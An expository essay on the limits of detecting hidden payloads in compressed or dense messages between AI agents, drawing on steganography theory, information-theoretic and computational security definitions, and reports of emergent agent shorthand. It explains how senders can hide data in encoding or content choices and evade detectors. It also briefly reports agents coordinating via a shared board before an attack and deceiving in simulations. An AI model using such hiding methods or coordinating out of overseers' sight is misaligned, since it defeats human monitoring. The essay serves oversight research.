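# Limits on detecting hidden content in well-compressed agent communications

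## What would an overseer of agent messages need to certify?

Steganography hides one message inside another so that an onlooker has no reason to think the hidden one exists, whereas encryption makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain view. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) begins with an ancient example, Herodotus's story of a warning that reached the Greeks underneath the wax of a writing tablet.

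An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks with some independence. Agents increasingly work in teams and send each other messages. The overseer is the person or program that inspects these messages. A payload is any information that a message carries to its receiver beyond what its declared purpose requires. For example, if an agent reports that a test passed and, through its choice of wording, also conveys something about a different project to its partner, that extra information is a payload, even if nobody meant harm.

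An overseer who reads English can begin to check messages written in English. Some agent messages are now much more compressed, and the most compressed look like random bits. An overseer would like to certify that these messages carry no hidden content, but it is not obvious what such a certificate would mean or what would justify issuing it.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of the situation is the prisoners' problem, which the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will let them exchange letters, but only if he can read everything in them. The prisoners accept and look for a way to hide the plan in letters that the warden will read and find harmless. In Anderson and Petitcolas's version, the warden knows whatever method the prisoners use and lacks only their shared key, a secret such as a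 string of random digits. Cryptographers have made the same assumption since the nineteenth century because they expect an opponent to learn the method sooner or later.

According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prison story to get academics working on a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union were planning sensors for each other's nuclear facilities that would report some facts, such as the number of missiles, and withhold others, such as their locations. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes 100 American missiles moving among 1,000 launch sites, with dummy transports to hide where they were. A sealed unit at each site would answer "missile" or "no missile" and attach a checksum from a Soviet-built module to prove the answer genuine. Simmons, who worked at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory,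 saw that the checksum could also encode the location. Identifying one site among 1,000 takes only about ten bits, since ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 cases. Some of the details are doubtful (a reader told ScienceBlogs that the treaty in the story did not limit that type of missile), and the scheme never went into service, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

An overseer of agent messages can learn from the host in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), who decrypts every transmission and confirms that it contains exactly the expected message. The host can do this without error and still miss a hidden payload, because several valid transmissions may represent the same message, and the choice among them can carry information. Simmons considers a channel that carries an open message plus r bits of authentication, which prove who sent it. Some of those r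 bits can carry hidden information instead, without changing the open message. With 16 bits of authentication, a forger has a one in 65,536 chance of getting a false message accepted. If ten of those bits are diverted, enough to identify a launch site, the forger's chance rises to one in 64, but the message still passes the host's check. Detecting the hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

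Most of this applies to agents, with the sending and receiving agents as the prisoners and the overseer as the warden. The overseer may be passive and only read the messages, or active and also alter them in transit, as postal censors used to do. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a case in which a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and the reply asked, "is father dead or deceased?"

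The analogy is imperfect, though. The treaty host knew in advance what each message should be. An overseer of agents debugging software usually does not, and the agents would have little need to send an answer that was already known. Prisoners also intend to deceive, whereas a payload between agents may be just a by-product of training. However, the overseer may own the agents and so may be able to inspect or rerun them, which a warden cannot do with a prisoner.

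### Telling one source of messages from another

Whether an overseer can detect a payload depends on how the payload changes the messages. The baseline for comparison is the cover distribution, which gives the probability that honest senders produce each possible message. As a simple example, suppose honest agents emit heads and tails with equal probability, while agents with a payload emit 60% heads and 40% tails.

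Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to describe a message drawn from a known distribution. It equals the sum, over all outcomes, of p × log₂(1/p), where p is the outcome's probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A 60/40 coin has a slightly lower entropy, 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits per flip, because its flips are slightly predictable.

Relative entropy measures, also in bits, how far one distribution departs from another. It is the sum of p × log₂(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same outcome, and it is zero only if the distributions are equal. For the 60/40 coin against the fair one:

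0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) = 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits per flip.

The figure for a series of independent flips is the sum of the figures for each flip, which is partly why theorists use it to define how secure a hiding method is.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 if the sender hides a payload and 0.5 if the sender is honest, so the distance is 0.1. Any detector raises an alarm when some event occurs, so the gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate can't exceed this distance. On a single flip, the best rule is to raise the alarm on heads, which catches a payload 60% of the time and flags an honest sender 50% of the time.

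More flips make a payload much easier to detect if it changes the distribution. Over 100 flips, the relative entropy reaches 2.9 bits. An overseer who raises the alarm at 56 or more heads will catch about 82% of the senders with a payload and accuse about 14% of the honest ones, which puts the total variation distance at nearly 0.7. If a payload leaves the distribution unchanged, both measures stay at zero however many flips there are, and the best detector does no better than guessing. The shared key matters because someone who holds it can read a payload from flips that may be indistinguishable from honest ones to everyone else.

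### Three kinds of dense traffic

People who worry about unreadable agent messages conflate quite different kinds: the output of compression programs, terse text, and lists of numbers that one model passes directly to another.

An entropy coder is a compression program that gives short codes to likely messages and long codes to unlikely ones, so that the average length comes close to the entropy. It would compress 1,000 flips of the 60/40 coin into about 971 bits. Those bits would look very much like flips of a fair coin, because a better coder could use any obvious pattern to compress them further. An overseer with the matching decoder can turn the bytes back into whatever went in. This recovers the open message, as the treaty host's decryption did, but it doesn't show whether the sender's choice among possible messages meant anything more. Anderson and Petitcolas observed that efficient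 compression might remove the redundancy in which hidden data lives, which is some reason for hope. Web servers routinely compress ordinary text in transit, but there seems to be no published count of how often agents exchange entropy-coded messages in 2026.

There is much more evidence about terse text. In September 2026 the New York company Emergence released a report on small societies of simulated agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) explains that the company built its platform because most tests of agents end within minutes, while the behaviour that matters may take weeks to appear. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes the new experiment, in which eight parallel worlds with the same rules and ten agents each were observed for 16 days. Seven worlds ran on one model each and the eighth on a mixture.

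Nobody had told the agents to invent anything, but within days the share of messages that the researchers could not understand rose steeply. It approached 55% in the world that ran on Google's Gemini, 50% in the one that ran on OpenAI's GPT and more than 40% in the one that ran on Anthropic's Claude. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek world and stayed below 5% for almost the whole period in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

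The headline on that article attributes a motive to the agents that the evidence does not support. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, objects that nobody has shown the agents were deliberately hiding their conversations. Some messages were compressed, and others relied on shared metaphors or on jargon with no clear referent. Each world also ran only once, so it is uncertain how reliably the effect recurs. Several terms had mundane meanings, such as "clean null" for the verified absence of a signal and "cold read" for an independent check to settle a dispute. The researchers could not interpret others, including "mouthless action-change". Fernández de Lis does mention episodes of deliberate deception in the simulation, but those are not evidence that the agents abbreviated their messages to deceive.

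Similar shorthand appears elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes controlled games in which agents start with human language and, under pressure, develop their own conventions. Baronchelli (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, tracked newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better. In follow-up experiments, independent populations settled on different conventions, so an overseer's glossary for one team may be of little use with the next.

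Shorthand can be harmful even if it began innocently. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation found a shared message board, where their use of words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" came to affect what they did. Baronchelli reads the investigation as showing that these conventions helped the agents organise their later attack on the company Hugging Face, though they did not cause it.

None of these findings gives a rate for agents working in an ordinary company. None of this text is close to random, either. One phrase in the Emergence worlds, "ledger remembers who", appeared nearly 5,000 times in 16 days. Text this repetitive is highly predictable, even if an outsider understands little of it, so an entropy coder would shrink it considerably.

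A language model turns text into lists of numbers called vectors, computes with them, and converts the result into tokens, the words and word fragments it writes. Some systems skip this conversion and pass the vectors directly to another model. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares 18 representative methods available by 15 July 2026 and still treats natural language as the typical medium between agents. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists systems that send a weighted average of word vectors, a model's internal state at a given point, or its cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read.

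Agents might exchange internal states instead of text because internal states have more bandwidth. Liu estimates that one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000. (A vector of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each in fact occupies 131,072.) Raw capacity is only an upper limit on how much information the receiver gets. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that wrote text.

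There is little public evidence of how widespread the practice is. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in December 2026 that agents are talking to each other in what some call neuralese, but according to Scribner he did not specify which agents or how many, and the known cases come from controlled experiments. Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its own models to use neuralese. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Neuralese in plain English* that the word does not usually cover plain English words with private meanings, so such a ban would not cover shorthand.

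Vectors have a good deal of structure, even though they look like noise to a person. Similar meanings tend to give similar vectors, and the numbers mostly fall within a narrow range of sizes, so only their last few digits look random. Of the three kinds of traffic, only entropy-coded bytes come close to randomness. But a team may also run its shorthand or vectors through an entropy coder, and the overseer then sees random-looking bytes in either case.

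### Three grades of certificate

An overseer who certifies such traffic might be claiming any of three things. The question is which of these claims an overseer can justify, and with what access to the agents.

The value of a report that no payload was found depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. In the coin example, finding nothing after one flip is almost no evidence that there is no payload. Finding nothing after 100 flips is some evidence, although the test would still miss the 60/40 sender about 18% of the time. If the sender's payload leaves the distribution unchanged, finding nothing is no evidence, however long the sample.

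An overseer can certify that a channel cannot carry a payload above N bits, whatever the agents do, by counting the choices open to the sender. If a format allows eight ways of writing a given report, the choice among them carries at most three bits, whatever key the agents share, and the overseer does not need to detect anything. Counting every choice is difficult because the sender also chooses when to send the message and, unless the overseer can check that the report is the one the agent should have sent, what it contains. N must also suit the stakes. A cap of ten bits per answer would be reassuring in many settings, but it would have been useless in the treaty case, where the secret fitted into ten bits. Small allowances also add up. At three bits per message, 1,000 messages can carry 3,000 bits, or about 375 characters of plain text.

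"No payload exists" is a claim about what actually happened. It can be true of a channel with ample room for hidden content if no one has used it, and in that case a cap on capacity cannot establish it. To certify it from the messages alone, an overseer would have to rule out every key and private convention that the two agents might share. Otherwise, the overseer must reduce N to zero or learn enough about the sender to know how it arrived at each message. The treaty host, who had decrypted every transmission and found exactly the expected text, would have felt entitled to certify that no payload existed, but had grounds to report only that a search had found none.

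## How does compression change the room for hidden data?

A payload has to sit in something the sender can vary without spoiling the message, such as the last digit of a pixel's brightness or the choice between two synonyms. Good compression strips out this variation because storing it takes up space, so an overseer might hope to leave no room for a payload by making agents compress their messages well. Anderson and Petitcolas asked what would happen if compression were perfect, and their answer is less reassuring.

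### The perfect-compression argument

Information theorists often assume that a compressor can remove all redundancy from any source of data. Suppose someone builds such a compressor for audio recordings, along with a decompressor that reverses the process. Nearly every string of bits of a given length must then decompress to an acceptable recording, because if many strings went unused, a better compressor could use them to make its output shorter.

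Encryption turns a payload into bits that look random. If a sender ran those bits through a perfect audio compressor in reverse, the result would be a recording that sounded normal to an overseer. Anderson (1996) made an earlier version of this argument in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, concluding that a warden can detect hidden messages only because perfect compression is unfeasible.

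*Lossless decompression and the generation of random samples* describes decompression as a way of drawing random samples. A decompressor fed random bits produces messages with the probabilities its designer built into it. If those probabilities exactly match the distribution of honest traffic (the cover distribution), no detector can tell the decompressor's output from honest traffic.

Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that where efficient compression is available, hiding information will usually be "either trivial or impossible, depending on the context". They don't spell out the contexts, but the obvious difference is who chooses the message. Hiding is trivial if a prisoner may send any recording he likes, but impossible if the warden gives him a recording and asks for its compressed form, because only one string is correct.

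They also warn that this is not a rigorous proof, because perhaps only a small share of random strings would decompress into acceptable recordings, a share that shrinks as some power of the length n. For example, if the share were 1 in n², only one string in a million would work at a length of 1,000 bits. The box would still be excellent by the usual standards of information theory, since leaving the other strings unused wastes only about 20 of the 1,000 bits (log₂ of a million). But a random string would almost always decompress into noise, and the overseer would notice.

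No perfect compressor exists for agents' messages, or for most other kinds of data. *Compression of Samplable Sources* treats entropy as the limit on compressed size when the method need not be practical, and offers efficient methods only for particular classes of source. Cryptography gives a simple reason for the difficulty. A program can stretch a 128-bit key into a million bits that look random. Their entropy is at most 128 bits, but if the program is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly compress them. The exact entropy of ordinary text is unknown, so nobody can say precisely how far a given compressor falls short of it.

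### A source that carries 469 bits

The argument is easier to check on a source with known probabilities. Suppose that a sensor emits 1,000 symbols, each of which is a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The entropy per symbol is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits,

so the 1,000 symbols carry about 469 bits.

Compression saves bits because most sequences of 1,000 symbols almost never occur. The lecture *Noisy channel coding theorem and LDPC codes* (Murray, 2012) explains that the number of 1s nearly always falls in a narrow range, and that compression needs only enough bits to number the sequences in that range. Here the sensor emits 100 zeros on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, but only about 2⁴⁶⁴ of them have exactly 100 zeros.

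Suppose the encoder lists the sequences from most to least probable, starting with those that have the fewest zeros, and assigns each a different 469-bit string until it runs out of strings partway through the sequences with 102 zeros. Each group of sequences with the same number of zeros is much larger than the one before it, so about 95% of the strings stand for a sequence with 101 or 102 zeros, and most of the others for one with 100. Fewer than one in a billion stand for a sequence with 90 zeros or fewer. An overseer who decodes a random 469-bit string will therefore almost certainly find a sequence that the sensor could easily have produced.

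The honest encoder in the example adds no room for a payload, because only one string is correct once the sensor has emitted its 1,000 symbols. An overseer who has the symbols can run the same encoder and compare the results. The string may look perfectly random, but it contains no information beyond the symbols.

Now suppose the format has 50 places where the encoder may write either of two values and the decoder ignores which one was chosen. Each sequence then has 2⁵⁰ permitted strings, and the message grows to 519 bits. The sender can use these choices to convey up to 50 bits to a partner who knows where to look. An overseer who decodes the message will still recover exactly the symbols the sensor emitted, just as Simmons's treaty host recovered exactly the expected text.

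Real formats allow choices like these. For example, DEFLATE, the format used in most ZIP files, specifies how a decoder must read the bytes, but different programs can compress the same file into different bytes. Fifty two-way choices can carry at most 50 bits, and fewer if the format forbids some combinations or the receiver can't see some of the choices.

The overseer may also be unable to check the sensor. In that case the sender can make up the readings, and any of the roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ plausible sequences will pass. The possible cases are as follows.

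| What the overseer can check | What the format allows | Largest payload |
|---|---|---|
| The readings | One string per sequence | 0 bits |
| The readings | 50 free two-way choices | 50 bits |
| Only that the readings are plausible | One string per sequence | About 469 bits |
| Only that the readings are plausible | 50 free two-way choices | About 519 bits |

Hidden capacity comes from the sender's freedom to choose, not from how random the message looks. An overseer could study the bits from the top row and the third row for a long time without telling them apart, even though the sender has no hidden capacity in one case and can fill the entire message with hidden data in the other. To find the capacity, an overseer has to know the format's rules and which facts the sender was supposed to report.

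### Choosing the encoding and choosing the content

A sender has encoding freedom if it can express the same meaning in several ways. Anderson and Petitcolas call a set of messages with the same meaning or effect an equivalence class. Their simplest example is a pair of synonyms, "can" and "is able to". A less obvious example is the order in which a program saves and restores the processor's registers, which often doesn't affect what the program does. Programmers tend to choose this order by habit, and IBM used these "birthmarks" in court against pirates who had copied the built-in software of one of its personal computers.

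A sender has content freedom if the overseer would accept any of several messages with different meanings. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine an author who encodes a message in the places a short story mentions and their order. Choosing five towns in order from a list of 20 allows 1,860,480 possibilities, enough to encode almost 21 bits. A censor could not change the towns without reworking the plot.

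Compression removes encoding freedom. A compressor that treats "can" and "is able to" as interchangeable needs only one code for both, and an overseer can remove this freedom entirely by enforcing a canonical encoding, in which each meaning has exactly one permitted message. But no compressor can remove the towns from the story, because they are part of the content it has to preserve. Similarly, if an agent must choose one of 1,024 equally good test cases and report its choice, the report can carry ten hidden bits, as many as the missile site required, however strict the format is.

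It is not always clear whether a sender's choice affects a message's content or only its encoding. An agent that lists three faults can put them in six different orders, so the order can carry about 2.6 bits. If the receiver repairs the faults in the order listed, the order is content. If the receiver sorts the list anyway, the order is only encoding, so the format could require alphabetical order. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a similar difficulty with maps: someone who draws a small map from a larger one has to make many arbitrary decisions about which bends of a coastline to keep, and a bend that doesn't matter to a motorist might matter to a sailor. An overseer therefore has to decide what a message is for before counting the ways of writing it.

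Better compression leaves an agent less room to hide data in its wording, but data hidden in the content is harder to rule out. A wordy message gives the agent many ways to express the same content, and an overseer can remove this freedom without knowing whether the message is true. In a dense message, most of the remaining freedom is in the choice of content. To rule out a payload there, the overseer needs to know what the agent should have said, which may take as much work as doing the agent's task.

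A dense message helps an overseer who knows its content, because it leaves little room for hidden data. Anderson and Petitcolas point out that if the payload looks random, its entropy adds to that of the message around it. If a 469-bit message is already full of sensor readings, a sender who wants to hide 50 more bits must lengthen the message or leave out some readings. An overseer who has the readings can detect either change.

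### The gap between lossless and lossy compression

Lossless compression preserves a message exactly, while lossy compression keeps only what matters, as a JPEG file does with a photograph. If two messages mean the same thing, a lossy compressor can replace both with one representative, but a lossless compressor must record which one the sender used. Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that the difference between the two compressed sizes bounds how much data can be hidden. In the sensor example, an exact record of the message takes 519 bits and the readings alone take 469, so the bound is 50 bits.

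They apply the same idea to a news agency that has to give a reasonably truthful account of events. Its covert capacity is at most H(E) − H(M), where H is entropy, M is the reports the agency is free to make, and E is the permitted ways of encoding them. The subtraction removes the variety that comes from the news, so the bound covers only the agency's freedom in how it writes the news up. If the agency could also invent the news, it could use some of the subtracted entropy for a payload.

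Anderson and Petitcolas describe the result as an upper bound and not a safety bound, meaning that it does not show how much a sender can hide without getting caught. Suppose that each of the 50 choices is between "can" and "is able to", and that honest agents write "can" 90% of the time. Each choice has only 0.469 bits of entropy, and all 50 together have about 23. A sender who used the full 50 bits would write "is able to" about 25 times where an honest sender would write it about five times, and an overseer who knew the usual frequency would see the difference at once. The total entropy is lower still if the choices depend on each other, as they do when a writer sticks to one phrase.

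An upper bound is more useful to an overseer than to a sender, because the overseer wants to know the most hidden data that could have got through. The 23-bit figure is an upper bound only if the sender keeps to the honest frequencies. A sender who doesn't mind being caught afterwards can still send 50 bits, so a cap that holds for any sender has to come from counting the permitted messages.

Measuring the gap with real compression programs introduces error because their output is on average longer than the entropy. Excess length in the lossless output widens the measured gap, and excess length in the lossy output narrows it. Suppose a lossless program produces 525 bits where the true figure is 519, and a lossy one produces 490 where the true figure is 469. The measured gap is 35 bits, but the true gap is 50. A poor lossy compressor makes the channel look safer than it is, so an overseer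 should treat a measured gap as an estimate, not a guarantee.

Not every hiding method involves neat classes of equivalent messages. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a series of images in which each differs imperceptibly from the next, but the first and last are clearly different. Agents' messages could drift in the same way through small rewordings. An overseer who accepts each rewording as having the same meaning can end up treating two messages with different meanings as equivalent, and then there is no fixed number of classes to count.

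### How random is the output of a good code?

The perfect-compression argument depends on honest compressed messages looking like random bits. Engineers widely believed this long before anyone proved a version of it, which is why information theorists call it folklore.

Visweswariah, Kulkarni and Verdú (1998), in *Source codes as random number generators*, proved under general conditions that the best variable-length codes, the kind that entropy coders use, are also the best generators of random bits in the long run. The result includes the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which needs no advance knowledge of the source's probabilities and is an ancestor of the method used in ZIP files. Han (2005), in *Folklore in source coding*, confirmed the folklore that compressed output looks almost completely random for codes that work at the optimal rate with a vanishing chance of error.

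The output is "almost" random only in the sense of a per-symbol average. Han measured the relative entropy between the output and truly random bits, then divided it by the number of symbols. This average goes to zero as messages get longer, but the total relative entropy may keep growing. The 60/40 coin shows why this is a weak standard. It differs only slightly from a fair coin on each flip, yet 100 flips are enough to catch most senders who use it.

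Hayashi's *Second order asymptotics in fixed-length source coding and intrinsic randomness* applies the stricter standard of total variation distance to codes whose output always has the same length. The results differ because messages vary in probability. In the sensor example, each additional zero makes a sequence less probable and adds about 3.2 bits to its ideal code length. The number of zeros has a standard deviation of 9.5, so the ideal code length has a standard deviation of about 30 bits around its average of 469.

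A code with a fixed length has to allow for this variation. The encoder that stopped at 102 zeros has no string for a sequence with more, and so it fails on over 40% of honest messages. Hayashi (2016), in *Finite-Block-Length Analysis in Classical and Quantum Information Theory*, gives approximate formulas for n symbols with entropy H each:

- length needed to compress with a failure rate of ε: nH + z√(nV);
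- number of nearly uniform bits that the source can supply, within a total variation distance of ε: nH − z√(nV).

V is the per-symbol variance of the ideal code length, and z depends on ε (about 2.33 for ε = 1%). For the sensor, √(nV) is the 30 bits just mentioned. Reliable compression therefore takes about 469 + 70 = 539 bits. The sensor can supply only about 469 − 70 = 399 nearly uniform bits, so a single code can't be both reliable and close to uniform.

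An overseer could exploit the difference by decoding a message and counting the zeros. If the encoder extends its list to fill all the 539-bit strings, about 98% of them stand for sequences with 124 or 125 zeros, because those sequences are by far the most numerous on the list. The sensor emits 124 or more zeros less than 1% of the time. The overseer can therefore tell a random string from one that encodes real sensor output almost every time, using a single message, even though the relative entropy is only about 0.07 bits per symbol. For a million symbols, the relative entropy falls to about 0.002 bits per symbol, but the total rises from 70 bits to about 2,200, and the two kinds of string remain just as easy to tell apart.

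Hayashi proved that better design cannot remove this conflict. For a source of independent symbols, the failure rate of a fixed-length code and the distance of its output from uniform must add to at least 1 as messages get longer. If failures become rare, the output must become almost completely distinguishable from random bits. The same holds if each symbol depends on the one before it. This is consistent with Han, who had noted that the folklore fails when judged by total variation distance.

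This weakens the perfect-compression argument for fixed-length codes. A 469-bit code decodes almost any random string to something plausible but is too unreliable to use, while a 539-bit code is reliable but makes random strings stand out. Even with the 469-bit code, a series of messages would expose a sender who hides data, because nearly all random strings decode to messages with 101 or 102 zeros, while the count in honest messages typically varies by nine or ten in either direction.

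The result does not apply directly to most real compressors, because their output varies in length. By the sampling argument, a variable-length decoder does reproduce the honest distribution if it has exactly the right probabilities and an endless supply of random bits. But real compressors use approximate probabilities, and their files have headers and definite ends. The lengths of the sensor's messages should also vary by about 30 bits, so a sender whose messages are all the same length would look odd. Real compressed streams therefore keep traces that a test might use. Finding them requires a good model of honest traffic, and Anderson observed that the danger for the prisoners is that the warden's model may be better than theirs.

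Engineers can remove the fixed-length traces, but this makes the output harder for an overseer to check. According to *Lossy Compression with Near-uniform Encoder Outputs* (Vellambi, Kliewer and Bloch, 2016), lossless compression just above the entropy can produce nearly uniform output only if the encoder uses some randomness of its own. A random seed shared by the encoder and decoder is enough if its length is roughly the square root of the number of symbols. *Coding Schemes for Achieving Strong Secrecy at Negligible Cost* (2015) shows that a much shorter seed will not work. For a million symbols, the seed would be on the order of 1,000 bits, which is little for the agents to share. However, an overseer without the seed can no longer rerun the encoder on the same symbols to check that the string is correct. To keep that check, the overseer has to hold a copy of every seed.

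Lossy compression doesn't need a separate seed. In one construction by Vellambi and colleagues, the encoder uses a small fraction of the source symbols only as randomness, so the receiver never gets an accurate copy of them. The output is close to uniform in total variation distance, but it depends only on the source, so an overseer who has all the source symbols, including those used as randomness, can reproduce it exactly.

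## When is hidden content provably undetectable?

Compression makes honest messages look like random bits, and encryption does the same to a hidden payload. An overseer can tell the two apart only if enough difference remains, and theorists have two exact ways to define when the difference is too small to detect. The first sets limits that hold for every overseer, however much computing power it has. The second sets limits only for overseers whose calculations must finish in a feasible time, but it can handle messages that depend on one another, as agents' messages do.

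### Detection as a hypothesis test

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a hypothesis test between two possible sources of a message: the cover distribution, C, and the distribution for a sender who adds payloads, S. The overseer knows both distributions and the hiding method but not the key, and has to decide which messages should raise an alarm. The overseer can accuse an honest sender (a false alarm, with probability α) or let a payload through (a miss, with probability β).

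Cachin calls a hiding method ε-secure if D, the relative entropy between C and S, is at most ε. If D is zero, the method is perfectly secure. The errors and D obey the inequality

α × log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) × log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ D.

The left-hand side is a relative entropy. It compares how often the alarm sounds for honest senders, α, with how often it sounds for senders with a payload, 1 − β. It can't exceed D because the alarm is the result of processing a message, and processing a message can't increase the relative entropy between its possible sources. This holds whether a statistical test, a person or a language model does the processing.

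Cachin pays particular attention to overseers who must never accuse an honest sender, perhaps because of a rule that protects innocent users. For these overseers α = 0, so the first term disappears and the inequality becomes log₂(1/β) ≤ D, or β ≥ 2⁻ᴰ. If D = 0.01, β is at least 2⁻⁰·⁰¹ ≈ 0.993, so the overseer misses at least 99.3% of payloads. Accepting some false alarms helps only a little when D is small.

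| D (bits) | Lowest possible miss rate with no false alarms | Highest possible detection rate with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 93.3% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

These are the best results an overseer could achieve. The 99.3% figure applies to a sender who imitates honest agents exactly in 99.3% of messages and otherwise writes something no honest agent ever would. Most senders are harder to catch. An honest sender flipping a fair coin can produce any series of heads and tails, so an overseer who refuses to risk a false accusation can never raise an alarm. The overseer therefore misses the 60/40 sender 100% of the time, although the floor on the miss rate for 100 flips is only about 13%.

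Over 1,000 independent messages at 0.01 bits each, D reaches 10 bits, and the floor on the miss rate drops from 99.3% to 0.1%. Cachin uses Stein's lemma to show that the best test's miss rate eventually falls at this exponential rate. A claim that a method is secure therefore means little without the number of messages it covers, unless D is exactly zero, which protects the sender indefinitely. Cachin's definition for repeated messages divides D by the number of messages, so a method can keep a score of 0.01 while the overseer becomes almost certain to catch the sender.

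A payload can be perfectly secret and still easy to detect. In one of Cachin's examples, honest senders produce random strings that always contain an even number of 1s. Another sender encrypts a one-bit payload, puts it in the first position and sets the last bit so that the number of 1s is odd. The overseer can learn nothing about the payload's content, but can always detect its presence by counting the 1s.

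### What compression does to the evidence

Since processing can't increase D, Cachin concludes that compressing messages after a sender has added payloads never makes detection easier. Lossless compression leaves D unchanged because the overseer can reverse it. Lossy compression may reduce D, sometimes only because it erases the payload along with the evidence. For example, a canonical encoding that gives "can" and "is able to" the same code erases any payload hidden in the choice between them. Requiring agents to compress their messages may therefore leave less room for payloads, but an overseer shouldn't expect it to help find them.

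In the simplest case, honest messages are uniformly random strings. A sender can then substitute a payload encrypted with a one-time pad, which combines each bit of the payload with a fresh random bit of key. The result is also uniformly random, so D is zero and the method is perfectly secure. Cachin objects to his own example: "But no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" A warden would ban random-looking letters outright, but an overseer who accepts well-compressed messages already allows traffic that looks much like them.

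Cachin also describes a universal scheme, which works even if nobody knows the cover distribution. It assumes that honest senders compress a series of independent readings from one source, using an algorithm that doesn't need to know the source's probabilities. A sender with a payload replaces some of the compressed bits with encrypted ones. Cachin shows that D is then at most the number of bits the compressor wastes, which is the length of the compressed string minus its entropy. Each wasted bit halves the guaranteed miss rate. An overseer who avoids false alarms will miss at least 99.3% of payloads if the compressor wastes 0.01 bits, and at least 50% if it wastes one bit.

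Reliable codes usually waste more than that. The 539-bit code in the sensor example wastes about 70 bits, so the guaranteed miss rate is only 2⁻⁷⁰, which is no protection. Cachin's proof avoids this problem only by averaging D over a growing number of readings, the same weak standard that Han applied to compressed output. So the universal scheme is less of a threat than its name suggests, at least with fixed-length codes.

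### A definition for overseers with limited computing power

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) introduced a definition based on computational indistinguishability, in which a payload is hidden if no feasible calculation can detect it. The identically titled journal version (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) presents the definition as a game in which an overseer must guess whether a sender is sending only honest messages or hiding payloads with a random key. The overseer knows the hiding method and all earlier messages, can draw honest messages for comparison, and may choose the payloads.

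The overseer's advantage is the difference between its probability of answering "payload" when there is one and when there isn't. A method is secure if this advantage is negligible for every overseer whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Negligible means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length as the key gets longer.

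This definition doesn't protect against a detector with unlimited computing power, but it lets a short key protect many messages, whereas a one-time pad uses up one bit of key for each bit of payload. It also allows each message to depend on everything before it. Hopper and colleagues point out that Cachin's universal scheme relies on all orderings of the messages being equally likely. This isn't true of agents' messages, since an agent normally reports finding a bug before it reports fixing it.

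Agents may not need to share a key beforehand. *Public-Key Steganography*, by von Ahn and Hopper, gives protocols for parties who have never exchanged a secret. Under cryptographic assumptions, these protocols work against an overseer with limited computing power, but no such protocol can work against one with unlimited computing power.

Hopper and colleagues prove that undetectable hiding is possible if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

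The theorem requires a source of honest messages with enough min-entropy. Min-entropy is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely message. A single reading in the sensor example is a 1 with probability 0.9, so its min-entropy is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits, while its entropy is 0.469 bits. Hopper and colleagues require a minimum amount of min-entropy in every run of a fixed number of messages, whatever the agents have said before.

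An overseer can sometimes make this condition fail. For example, an agent may have to report "pass" or "fail" in a format that allows only one way of writing each. If the overseer has the test log, the correct message has a probability of 1 and no min-entropy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the sender can hide anything undetectably. To someone without the log, both messages would be plausible. Cachin similarly says that when everyone knows about an outside event, such as the weather, the overseer should compare a message with what honest senders would write given that event, rather than with their average over all circumstances.

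The sender must also be able to sample honest messages from the source for any given history. The proof assumes that these samples are perfect and independent, and that the sender can return to an earlier point and sample again. Hopper and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only under these assumptions. A person might be unable to write several independent versions of a letter, and a real warden would take advantage of that. Hopper and colleagues also prove that any secure hiding method needs such samples, because the method could itself generate convincing honest messages.

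A language model comes closer than a person to a perfect supply of honest messages, because the software that runs it can return to the same text and generate another continuation. But an agent doesn't necessarily control that software, and its honest messages also depend on files and tool results that it may not be able to sample again.

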